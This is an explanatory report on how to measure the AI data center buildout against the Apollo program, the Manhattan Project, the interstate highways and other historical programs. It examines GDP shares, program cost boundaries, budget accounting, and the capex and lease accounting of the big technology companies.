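# Measuring AI investment against historical technology programs

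## What the comparisons claim and what they need to measure

The AI buildout is the construction and equipping of data centers, including their chips and power supply, to train and run AI models. A few American companies do most of the spending. In late October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which based the figure on the companies' own guidance. Companies report this spending on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets as capital expenditure, or capex. Few people can easily grasp sums that large, so journalists, investors and lobbyists compare them to large American undertakings of the past, usually the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the interstate highways and the nineteenth-century railroads.

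The Manhattan Project, the US government's secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb, ran from 1942 to 1946 and produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Apollo was NASA's program to land people on the Moon and bring them home. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and the first crew landed in July 1969. The federal government alone funded both programs, and each had a goal that anyone could check. The AI buildout has several funders, most of them private and competing with one another, and no agreed endpoint.

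### The comparisons in circulation

On February 7, 2026, The Wall Street Journal ran an article by Meghan Bobrowsky, Drew An-Pham and Alana Pipe comparing the cost of AI with that of the Moon landing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend up to $670 billion that year, which the reporters put at 2.1% of U.S. gross domestic product (GDP). Their chart put average annual spending at 2.0% of GDP for the railroads of 1850–59, 0.4% for the interstate highways of 1955–70, and 0.2% for Apollo. Only the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 was higher than AI, at 3.0%.

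The $670 billion is the sum of the highest projection for each company: $200 billion for Amazon, $185 billion for Alphabet, $150 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion for Meta. It includes all their capital spending, so it counts Amazon's warehouses as well as its data centers. Guidance has risen since then. The October figure is roughly 2.3% of GDP, using the GDP of about $32 trillion that the reporters' ratio implies. The larger problem is that the AI figure covers one record year, while the railroad, highway and Apollo figures are averages over ten to sixteen years, including slow years.

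Readers easily confuse a program's annual share of GDP with its total over several years. Rabb (2026), in *Tax and Economic Effects of Data Center Investment in Texas*, attached the whole article to her testimony before a Texas Senate committee. Her testimony described the 2026 buildout as bigger than the railroads "over 10 years" and ten times the size of Apollo "over 8 years". The chart does not support either statement. Ten years of railroad building at 2.0% add up to 20% of one year's GDP, nearly ten times the AI figure for 2026. Fourteen years of Apollo at 0.2% add up to about 2.8%, a somewhat larger share than the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

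Reuters journalists Vineet Khare and Mayank Bhatt instead added up AI investment over many years, putting the total since 2013 at $1.6 trillion. In GIJN's interview *Making Trillions Make Sense*, Bhatt explained that figures in the trillions are hard to grasp on their own, so the two looked for historical comparisons such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026), which is largely about data centers, later printed the Reuters total beside roughly $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, both in today's dollars.

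Very little of the $1.6 trillion is data centers. The same total appears in the 2025 edition of the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. According to Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* (2026), the total covers mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings worldwide from 2013 to 2024. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that the data cover deals involving privately held AI companies and exclude publicly traded technology firms and any company's internal spending on research or infrastructure. The Journal and Reuters figures therefore cover almost entirely different money.

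Al Jazeera's country figures for private investment add up to $757 billion, so mergers, stakes and offerings make up more than half of its $1.6 trillion worldwide total. When one company buys another, ownership changes but no servers are built. In the same article, Al Jazeera puts the cost of Apollo at $250 billion and the interstate highways at $620 billion, in 2024 dollars. The worldwide AI total is more than six times the cost of Apollo and two and a half times the cost of the highways. American private investment in AI, at $471 billion, is a little under twice the cost of Apollo and less than the cost of the highways.

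Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, instead takes each program's biggest year of spending and expresses it as a share of that year's GDP. His figures differ from the Journal's for all four entries that appear on both lists.

| Program | The Journal, percent of GDP | Tunguz, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.0 (average, 1850–59) | 6.0 (1870) |
| Interstate highways | 0.4 (average, 1955–70) | 2.0 (1964) |
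| Apollo | 0.2 (average, 1960–73) | 0.7 (1966) |
| AI | 2.1 (2026, projected) | 1.6 (2024) |

AI leads in the Journal's column but trails the railroads and the highways in the other. Part of the gap comes from comparing averages with peaks, but some of Tunguz's entries do not fit his own rule. He gives interstate spending in 1964 as $142 billion in 2025 dollars, nearly a quarter of what Al Jazeera reports for the entire system from 1956 to 1992, so the figure probably includes other roads. He puts the Manhattan Project at $36 billion and 0.9% of GDP in 1945, but TechRadar and Al Jazeera report $36 billion for the whole project, which suggests that he divided the total cost by a single year's GDP. His AI figure for 2024, $500 billion, is also about twice what others count. Understanding AI (2025), a newsletter, put the capex of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle that year at $241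 billion, or 0.82% of GDP.

Fin Moorhouse's April 2026 chart of US megaprojects has two versions, the original in dollars and a redrawing in shares of GDP. The choice of measure can change how the projects rank. A project from a century ago looks modest beside a modern one in inflation-adjusted dollars, but it drew on a far smaller economy.

### Sum, period, place and adjustment

Each of these comparisons requires deciding which spending to count, where and over what period, and how to make dollars from different years comparable.

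The sum depends first on what "investment" means. In everyday speech, it covers any money put in to earn a return, including money used to buy shares in a startup. The national accounts, the official statistics on an economy's output, investment, consumption and trade, use a narrower definition. The *Glossary* (2016) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, defines gross private fixed investment as additions and replacements to the stock of private fixed assets, without deducting depreciation (the loss of value through wear and obsolescence). Fixed assets are produced things that stay in use for more than a year: structures, equipment, and intellectual property such as software. This definition includes a new data center but excludes a stake in an AI startup. It also excludes the Louisiana Purchase, because the land was not produced.

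The research group Epoch AI found that the big data center operators define capex differently when they talk to investors. Some include finance leases (long-term rentals that work much like purchases) and others don't. For *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, Epoch AI built one consistent measure from the firms' financial filings. Capex leaves out most salaries, whereas the usual totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo include wages and operating costs along with construction.

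A comparison can use one peak year, an average or a running total, and it can include forecasts. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reported that the largest operators' capex was 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and that analysts expected about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, compared with peaks of 1.2% for the telecom boom in 2000 and 6.6% for housing in 2005. Some of the most striking claims rest on such forecasts. In September 2026, the Journal relied on a projection that runs to 2032 when it called the buildout the country's biggest economic bet (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*). Nobody yet knows whether the companies will spend that money, while the railroad and Apollo figures describe money already spent.

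The large technology companies build all over the world, which makes their spending hard to compare with national figures. The Journal divided their worldwide capex by American GDP. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared the four companies' plans, then about $650 billion, with the $4.3 trillion a year that all American businesses were investing in offices, factories, machinery and software. It also cautioned against mapping any single company's actions onto a figure such as GDP.

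One remedy is to start from national statistics. Epoch AI estimates data center investment in the United States by attributing to AI the growth in computer investment above its earlier trend. It checks the result against net imports of AI chips and the American share of sales at Nvidia, the leading chip designer. For networking equipment, it assumes that the United States accounts for 70% of the world market. The distortion from using worldwide capex may be moderate, since the boom is concentrated in the United States. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* reports that computer investment in Canada and Britain was still below its 2022 highs.

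The remaining choice is whether to adjust spending for price changes or divide it by GDP. Nominal dollars are the dollars people paid at the time. Real dollars correct for price changes using a price index, which economists call a deflator in this use. Dividing by GDP needs no price index, because the spending and the GDP are both in the same year's nominal dollars. BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* briefly defines GDP as the value of final goods and services produced within the United States. It equals consumer spending, private investment and government spending, plus exports and minus imports. An imported server is added as investment and then subtracted as an import, so AI spending worth 2% of GDP need not mean that 2% of American output went into AI.

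The two adjustments can give very different answers. In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, Officer and Williamson use the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. Adjusted with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, that is $507 million in 2011 dollars. A building that took the same share of the economy in 2011 would have cost about $8.1 billion. Officer and Williamson say the better measure depends on what the person asking wants to know.

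### Three questions behind one chart

Some people compare AI spending with Apollo to find out how much else Americans could have had from the same workers, materials and savings. Spending as a share of that year's GDP suits this purpose because it compares the program with what the economy could produce at the time. Officer and Williamson describe this share as the measure of an item's importance to society as a whole. The AI figure should then count only spending inside the United States, and a comparison should match peak years with peak years or totals with totals. Even a carefully calculated share leaves out some of the strain on the economy. The Manhattan Project, for example, had to find engineers and copper while, by Tunguz's count, more than a third of GDP was going to the war.

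Other comparisons concern what an investment will leave in place after twenty years. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky objected, in remarks Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, that AI data centers are short-lived and need frequent hardware replacement, unlike railroads, which last a century. Gross investment counts a mile of track and a rack of chips equally if they cost the same. Net investment subtracts depreciation, so it is the right measure for this question. If a country spent the same share of GDP on each for a decade, the rail spending could leave a national network, while the chip spending would leave a stock of which only the last few years' purchases were worth much. Net investment is harder to apply to Apollo, because its giant rockets flew once each and much of what it left behind was knowledge, which no depreciation schedule captures well.

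Comparisons with the Manhattan Project in particular often suggest that spending on that scale will soon lead to a breakthrough. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses a working definition in which the US government starts the project, the project pools private computing resources, and investment in computing reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

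In that definition, the GDP share sets the size of a budget but not the date a capability will arrive. To estimate what capability a budget will produce, one needs to know how much computing power the money buys and how much of that power goes into developing new models, since many data centers exist to run finished models for users. One also needs evidence on how abilities grow with computing power and research. Adjusting for consumer price inflation doesn't show how much computing power the money buys. Our World in Data uses consumer prices for its AI series because no comprehensive index of AI-specific prices exists, and it notes that some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper. The same real sum therefore buys more computing power in 2026 than it did a few years earlier. The historical programs are also little help in predicting a date. On Tunguz's figures, the Manhattan Project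 and Apollo took similar shares of GDP, 0.9% and 0.7%, but the bomb took about three years and the Moon landing eight.

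## What the state programs cost

Comparing AI spending with a past government program requires a program boundary, which is a rule for deciding which costs belonged to the program. Estimates of Apollo's cost range from $19.4 billion to $28 billion, and NASA's entire budget over the same years, 1960 to 1973, was $49.4 billion. All of these figures are in nominal dollars, so inflation doesn't explain the differences.

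### What counts as Apollo

In the 1960s NASA's budget had three main accounts. The research and development account paid for spacecraft, rockets and mission operations, the construction account for buildings and launch sites, and the administrative account for salaries and overhead. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) traces much of the disagreement over Apollo's cost to these accounts. Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration, rebuilt the spending year by year from the budgets NASA submitted to Congress for fiscal years 1961 to 1974. The direct costs, from the research and development account, came to $20.6 billion. Indirect costs added $5.2 billion, including the space centers now known as Johnson, Kennedy and Stennis, their staff, and the network that tracked the spacecraft.

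| Total, 1960–73 (nominal) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $19.4 billion | Most of Apollo's research and development account |
| $20.6 billion | All direct costs, as Dreier rebuilt them |
| $25.4 billion | NASA's own total, sent to Congress in 1973 |
| $25.8 billion | Dreier's direct and indirect costs |
| $28.0 billion | The same, plus Project Gemini and the robotic Moon missions |
| $49.4 billion | Everything NASA did |

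The lowest figure comes from *Apollo by the Numbers*, a reference book by Richard Orloff on NASA's history website, which reprints tables from the 1970s. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, uses it. Dreier advises against using the figure at all. The table it comes from combines money NASA had only asked for with money it had committed in contracts. It lists no money for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, though the rocket first flew in 1961. It also includes 1962 reentry and biomedical tests that Dreier could find only in a budget request, and he believes NASA never spent that money on Apollo.

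The Congressional Research Service found both $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion on NASA's website as the cost of Apollo. It guessed that analysts disagreed about whether to include Skylab, the space station NASA launched in 1973, and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. In Dreier's accounts, ground facilities, salaries and overhead make up most of the $6 billion gap, which points to a simpler explanation.

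Dreier's $25.8 billion is within 1.6% of the total NASA gave Congress. He included work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo officially began, so his total for launch vehicles is $9.4 billion, against NASA's $9.1 billion. He would also add $1.3 billion for Gemini, whose crews practiced in Earth orbit the rendezvous that a Moon landing required, and $0.9 billion for the robotic craft that mapped the lunar surface. NASA budgeted for both separately, but both served the landing. The resulting $28 billion is the better figure for the cost of reaching the Moon, while $25.8 billion is better for Apollo alone. The $49.4 billion NASA spent in those years also paid for work unrelated to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which presents Dreier's data, puts the share spent on Apollo and its related programs at about three-fifths.

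### Money granted, committed and paid

A government agency asks Congress for money for a program, and Congress appropriates some or all of it. The appropriation gives the agency budget authority, which is the power to commit the money. The agency then signs contracts, creating commitments called obligations, and pays the contractors as they do the work. These payments are called outlays. Dreier's yearly figures are obligations, which NASA reported to Congress two years later. The request for fiscal 1969, for example, contains the actual obligations for fiscal 1967.

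Budget authority for NASA as a whole peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Outlays peaked a year later at $5.93 billion, according to *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, OpenTheBooks' spending profile of the agency. From 1962 through 1964, Congress granted NASA $10.6 billion and the agency paid out $8.0 billion. By 1970, the totals since 1962 were $38.3 billion granted and $37.2 billion paid out, a difference of 3%. Choosing between budget authority and outlays therefore has little effect on the program's measured total cost, but it can shift the peak by a year and change its height. A technology company's guidance for next year is closer to a budget request than to an outlay.

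### Two peak shares for one program

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP. Epoch AI uses about 0.8% for the peak of the Apollo years in its estimate of the size of a hypothetical national AI project. The figures differ because the Congressional Research Service counted only Apollo, at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, while Epoch AI counted all of NASA.

Both are consistent with official GDP. The federal fiscal year then began on July 1, so fiscal 1966 ran from July 1965 to June 1966. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Gross Domestic Product and Deflators Used in the Historical Tables* gives GDP for that period as $757.2 billion.

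| Spending in fiscal 1966 | Billions of dollars | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs only | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| NASA, research and development account | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| NASA, budget authority | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| NASA, outlays | 5.9 | 0.78 |

The Congressional Research Service gives the $4.5 billion as NASA's total funding for the year. It took the number from the same family of 1970s tables. Dreier found that the "NASA total" in those tables leaves out construction and administration. Tunguz labels his 0.7% for 1966 "Apollo Program", but it matches NASA's entire budget authority.

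The 0.4% is a little low for Apollo because it leaves out indirect costs, which added a quarter to the direct costs over the life of the program. If the same ratio held in 1966, Apollo cost about $3.8 billion that year, or 0.5% of GDP. The true figure may be lower, since NASA had to build many of its ground facilities before it could use them.

When Apollo is used to size a new program, it matters a great deal whether the figure covers Apollo alone or all of NASA. Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, which it converts to about $122 billion a year today, and it converts NASA's 0.8% to about $244 billion. An AI project on the scale of Apollo alone would cost much closer to $122 billion a year.

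Apollo's spending also fell before the program succeeded. NASA's outlays more than tripled between fiscal 1962 and 1964. By fiscal 1969, which ended about two weeks before the first Moon landing mission launched, they were 28% below their peak. In *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976) link the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development and procurement into operations. The Planetary Society describes this pattern as usual for development projects, which spend most heavily well before their first real use.

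### The Manhattan Project's factories

The Manhattan Project has two common totals, about $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion, which differ mainly in their closing dates. The lower one, from Brookings' study of nuclear weapons costs, runs to the end of 1945. The higher one, in the Congressional Research Service report, adds 1946, the last year before the Army handed the work to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Either total is more than 12 times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

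Some accounts give the Manhattan Project's late-1946 spending total as the total at the end of the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces an Energy Department history, puts spending at about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war". According to monthly records, spending was roughly $1.75 billion at the end of August 1945 and reached $2.19 billion only in December 1946. These figures come from *The New World*, a history of the Atomic Energy Commission by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Stan Norris, a historian of the project, copied them into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

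The Manhattan Project spent $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, mostly on making the explosive material for the bombs. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, received 63% of the money, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, received 21%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%, and a separate budget line for research received another 4%. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge alone cost $512 million, nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos.

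In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein also used Hewlett and Anderson's division of the costs into "plant" and "operations". Plant came to $1.38 billion, or 73% of the total. They did not define the terms, and Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means construction and other one-time purchases, while operations means daily costs such as labor and electricity. He concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants as a backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but made little use of their output during the war.

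AI capex leaves out most salaries, so its closest match in the Manhattan Project is the $1.38 billion spent on plant, not the full $1.89 billion. Apollo is a worse match because ground facilities, salaries and overhead together made up only a fifth of its cost. Most of the rest went on designing, building and flying rockets and spacecraft.

### The year the bomb project peaked

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year of Manhattan Project funding, as does an earlier edition of the same report (Stine 2008). A peak that late would be strange, since the war ended in 1945. Wellerstein, using a once-secret personnel report, found that construction peaked in early 1944 and that employment peaked that June at 125,310 people.

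The monthly records can be totaled by calendar year or by the government's fiscal year, which ended on June 30.

| Year | Calendar year, millions of dollars | Fiscal year, millions of dollars | Fiscal year, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16 | – | – |
| 1943 | 345 | 77 | 0.04 |
| 1944 | 939 | 730 | 0.35 |
| 1945 | 610 | 857 | 0.39 |
| 1946 | 281 | 356 | 0.16 |
| 1947 | – | 171 (six months) | 0.07 |

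Spending peaked in calendar year 1944 and fiscal year 1945, and 1946 was not the peak however the months are grouped into years. The most expensive month was August 1944, at $111 million.

The discrepancy probably comes from a mistake in the note beneath the Congressional Research Service table. The report's figure of 0.4% of GDP is correct for fiscal 1945 and for calendar 1944, when spending was about 0.44% of the average GDP of the two fiscal years that year overlaps. In fiscal 1946, spending was only 0.16% of GDP. So the analysts appear to have calculated the share from the right year's spending and then named the wrong year. They cite the same appendix of *The New World* that contains the monthly figures, and Brookings, which also uses that appendix, names 1944 as the year of highest spending.

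The records also explain Tunguz's 0.9% for 1945. The bomb project's entire $1.89 billion equals 0.85% of fiscal 1945 GDP ($221.4 billion), about twice the share it took in its peak year. In their peak spending years, the bomb project took about 0.4% of GDP and Apollo took 0.4% to 0.5%.

### The first bombs and the arsenal

The Manhattan Project's cost total stops soon after the first bombs and leaves out the aircraft that carried them. Brookings excludes Project Silverplate, which modified 46 B-29 bombers for the atomic missions and trained their crews, at a cost of $76 million in 1996 dollars. The B-29 itself is a much larger omission. Wellerstein multiplied a unit cost of about $640,000 by the 3,970 aircraft built and got roughly $2.5 billion, which is more than the bomb project cost, even without the plane's development. Leaving the B-29 out is defensible because the Army Air Forces wanted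 it for conventional bombing anyway, though the bomb was useless without a way to deliver it.

Most of the later spending on nuclear weapons went to delivery. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) reported that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programs from 1940 through 1996, in 1996 dollars. That was about 250 times the cost of the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945, which was $21.6 billion in the same dollars. Launch systems, defenses, and the means of targeting and controlling the weapons accounted for 86% of the total. Producing plutonium, enriched uranium and other bomb materials from 1948 on cost $165.5 billion. In 1953 alone, after the Korean War set off a rapid expansion, the government committed almost as much to these materials as the whole Manhattan Project had cost.

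The $5.5 trillion total also depends on how much general military spending is counted as nuclear. In the 1950s the armed forces spread nuclear weapons through units that also fought with ordinary ones, and nobody kept separate accounts. Schwartz and his colleagues assigned 15% of the cost of these general forces to nuclear weapons, which came to $1.2 trillion. Raising the share to 20% would add $400 billion, more than eighteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Schwartz calls this the biggest unknown in the study. He suspects the true share was much higher in the 1950s and 1960s, so he treats the total as a minimum.

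The bomb shows the difference between developing a technology and deploying it, meaning producing and using it at scale, though the line between them is not sharp. The $5.5 trillion includes research on later warheads and missiles, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories that could keep producing. Brookings calculates that the four bombs made by August 1945 cost an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars, based on all spending up to then. A fifth bomb would have cost far less because the plants already existed. Wellerstein found that officials at the time hardly tracked what an extra bomb cost.

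Spending on the AI buildout combines development and deployment costs, because the same data center can train new models and run finished ones. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion covers work only through the first few weapons, so it is close to a development cost alone and isn't directly comparable to the big technology companies' entire capex. Spending on nuclear weapons through the 1950s would be a fairer comparison for the whole buildout.

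Apollo never had a deployment phase of this kind, since no larger program followed that used its rockets to send people to the Moon regularly. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that the program had met its objectives and needed no money for fiscal 1974. NASA used leftover hardware for other missions. A Saturn V launched Skylab in 1973, and a smaller Saturn IB launched an Apollo capsule that met a Soviet spacecraft in 1975.

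### Highways and energy research

Spending on the interstate highways went almost entirely to deployment, since engineers already knew how to build roads. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorized about $25 billion in federal funding over thirteen years, with the federal government generally paying 90% of the cost and the states 10%. Annual authorizations started at about $1 billion in fiscal 1957, rose to $1.7 billion in 1958 and $2.0 billion in 1959, stayed at $2.2 billion from 1960 to 1967, and then fell to $1.5 billion and $1.0 billion in the final two years. These amounts capped what the government could commit, and Congress raised the later ones as costs grew.

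The system took much longer to build and cost much more than planned under the act. The Federal Highway Administration's final estimate, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, with a federal share of $114.3 billion and a state share of $14.6 billion. That total adds 1950s dollars to 1980s dollars, which were worth far less. It also covers only the roads built under the interstate construction program and omits existing toll roads that became part of the network, so the full system cost more.

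With the states' 10% share added, the $2.2 billion authorized for 1964 becomes about $2.4 billion, or just under 0.4% of that year's GDP, which agrees with the Journal's average for 1955–70. Tunguz's 2.0% for 1964 would be nearly $13 billion, about half the federal money that the 1956 act set aside for all thirteen years, so it most likely covers all road spending by every level of government. Interstate spending alone took about the same share of GDP in a typical year as Apollo did in its peak year, but it stayed near that level for much longer.

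Federal energy research is the hardest of the four programs to define because it has no obvious start or end. The government had funded nuclear power research through the Atomic Energy Commission since the 1940s. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress combined that work with other energy programs, and in 1977 it created the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service counts $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, spent on energy technology research by the department and its predecessors from fiscal 1974 to 2008. A third of that, $40 billion, was spent from 1975 to 1980. Spending in those six years averaged about $7 billion a year, as much as the service's yearly average for Apollo, compared with about $3 billion a year over the full 35 years. At its peak, the program took 0.1% of GDP.

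The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, and it paid for the finished product. Energy research depended on private companies to adopt the results, so the research budget covers little of what deployment would have cost. Congress tried to pay for some of the deployment in 1980, when it set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too uncertain. The program ended in 1986, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

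The report ranks energy research above Apollo in total cost, at $118 billion against $98 billion. But the $98 billion is the faulty $19.4 billion converted to 2008 dollars. At the same rate, Dreier's $25.8 billion would be about $130 billion, so Apollo cost more, unless the energy figures leave out comparable spending on buildings and staff.

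## Company capital expenditure

Spending on government programs is recorded in budgets and appropriations, while the AI buildout is recorded mostly in company accounts, as capital expenditure (capex). Capex covers long-lived purchases, which accountants record as assets instead of charging the whole price against that year's profit. It excludes electricity, ordinary rent and most salaries, which are operating expenses.

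### What the figure includes

A large technology company's capital expenditure covers land, data center buildings, their substations and cooling systems, and the servers inside. It also covers offices, warehouses in Amazon's case, and the data centers that store photos, run email and host other firms' websites. Company accounts don't separate AI from the rest, and any division would be partly arbitrary because one data center can do both AI and other work.

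In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, Columbia Business School finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh put the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He projected more than $800 billion for 2026. The 2020 figure predates the release of ChatGPT, so it gives a crude estimate of the companies' non-AI spending. Subtracting it would lower the 2025 total by about a quarter and the 2026 total by about an eighth. The true non-AI share is probably larger, since ordinary cloud computing has also grown since 2020.

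The totals also include spending outside the United States. Epoch AI uses 70% as the approximate American share of hyperscaler capex. At that rate, about $560 billion of the projected $800 billion would go to sites in the United States.

### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $515 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier. The four companies have spent more than $2 trillion on capital expenditure in their history, about a quarter of it in those nine months.

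Their plans for the full year rose sharply between January and July and then barely changed.

| Planned 2026 capex, billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Under their October plans, the companies would spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for five companies, at least $60 billion above these plans. Spending by Oracle, which is not in the table, and differences in definition would have to account for the gap.

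Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Understanding AI reported a lower total, $241 billion, even though it also included Oracle. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two sources count leases.

### Purchases and leases

A company can buy or lease a data center. Accountants classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life or commits the tenant to paying most of the asset's value. Any other lease is an operating lease, and its payments are rent.

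If a company pays cash for a $10 billion building, its capex rises by $10 billion. If it signs a finance lease instead, the effect depends on how the company defines capex. Microsoft's headline capex includes the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta's includes only the principal repayments, which are spread over many years. Neither company's capex would include the building under an operating lease.

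Microsoft's definition of capital expenditure seems to include leased buildings. According to Fitzgerald, the company cut its plan by $5 billion in October because "third party capacity" was delivered late. A landlord's delay can lower a tenant's capital expenditure only if the tenant counts leased buildings.

Most signed leases are not yet on the balance sheet, because a lease is recorded there when the landlord hands over the asset. In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cited a count by the rating agency Moody's of about $970 billion in lease commitments among the hyperscalers, $660 billion of it not on their balance sheets. This money will be paid over many years, so adding it to a single year's capex would overstate that year's spending.

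The five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, including more than $1 trillion from Alphabet, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total is nearly four times their expected capex for 2026. It includes future purchases, which will become capex, and rent and energy bills, which mostly won't.

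A company's capex includes the full price of the servers it buys, whether it pays with profits or borrowed money. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that the hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Capex doesn't include spending on assets that somebody else owns.

### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana shows how a company can have a data center built for its own use while keeping the cost out of its capital expenditure. The campus will be able to draw about 2 gigawatts of electric power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Its stated cost is around $30 billion.

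Meta first owned all of Hyperion, then sold 80% for about $2.5 billion to Blue Owl, an investment firm that specializes in private credit, or lending outside the banks and the public bond market. In October 2025 the resulting joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. Because Meta holds only a minority stake, it does not include Beignet's debt or construction spending in its own accounts.

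Meta will be the only tenant, under five successive four-year leases running from 2029, when the site should open, to 2049, when the debt falls due. Every four years Meta can give up some or all of the campus. The venture would then sell the part Meta gave up, and Meta would pay the difference if the sale brought in less than a guaranteed minimum. This guarantee protects the lenders if Meta leaves.

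At each renewal date, Meta must therefore either commit to more rent or become liable under the guarantee. Neither obligation is on its balance sheet today. *史上最大投资潮*, Xu Chao's report on a Brookings podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, explains that American accounting rules test each obligation separately, and neither reaches the 70% likelihood that would require Meta to record it. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the result a "probability vacuum".

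The arrangement costs more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet pays 6.58% interest, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta will cover through its rent. In return, Meta reports less debt and less capex, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that investors value it more highly as a result.

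The $30 billion probably doesn't cover the servers. It comes to $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for an AI campus's buildings and power equipment. He estimates another $28 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, so filling Hyperion with servers would take about $56 billion more. If Meta buys the servers, they will appear in its capex, and only about a third of the campus's full cost will be missing from it.

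Companies can also keep servers off their balance sheets. The Economist's *Big tech’s Frankenstein finance and BYO energy for data centres* reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would lease $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips from a company set up by one of its investors. Oracle has reportedly raised $66 billion through similar vehicles to build capacity for OpenAI. By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, lenders have put about $1.4 trillion into such structures.

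An online analysis, *The economics of the AI boom*, tried to correct for the omission in 2026, raising a capex figure by roughly a fifth, from $646 billion to about $786 billion. Such a correction has to avoid double counting. If a developer spends $10 billion on a building and Microsoft then takes it on a finance lease, adding the developer's spending to Microsoft's capex counts the building twice.

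### Four ways to estimate the total

Besides capex, researchers estimate AI investment from official statistics, chip makers' sales, and the cost of planned data centers.

| Method | Latest figure | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Add up five hyperscalers' capex | Over $400 billion in 2025, over $800 billion expected in 2026 | Includes foreign and non-AI spending, omits data centers that others own |
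| Use US statistics on computers and construction | About $185 billion a year in early 2026 (rough) | Treats all growth above an old trend as AI |
| Use chip makers' revenue | About $73 billion a quarter for Nvidia in early 2026 | Covers one supplier and no buildings |
| Multiply cost per gigawatt by capacity | $10.3 trillion over 2025–32 | Relies on data centers that don't exist yet |

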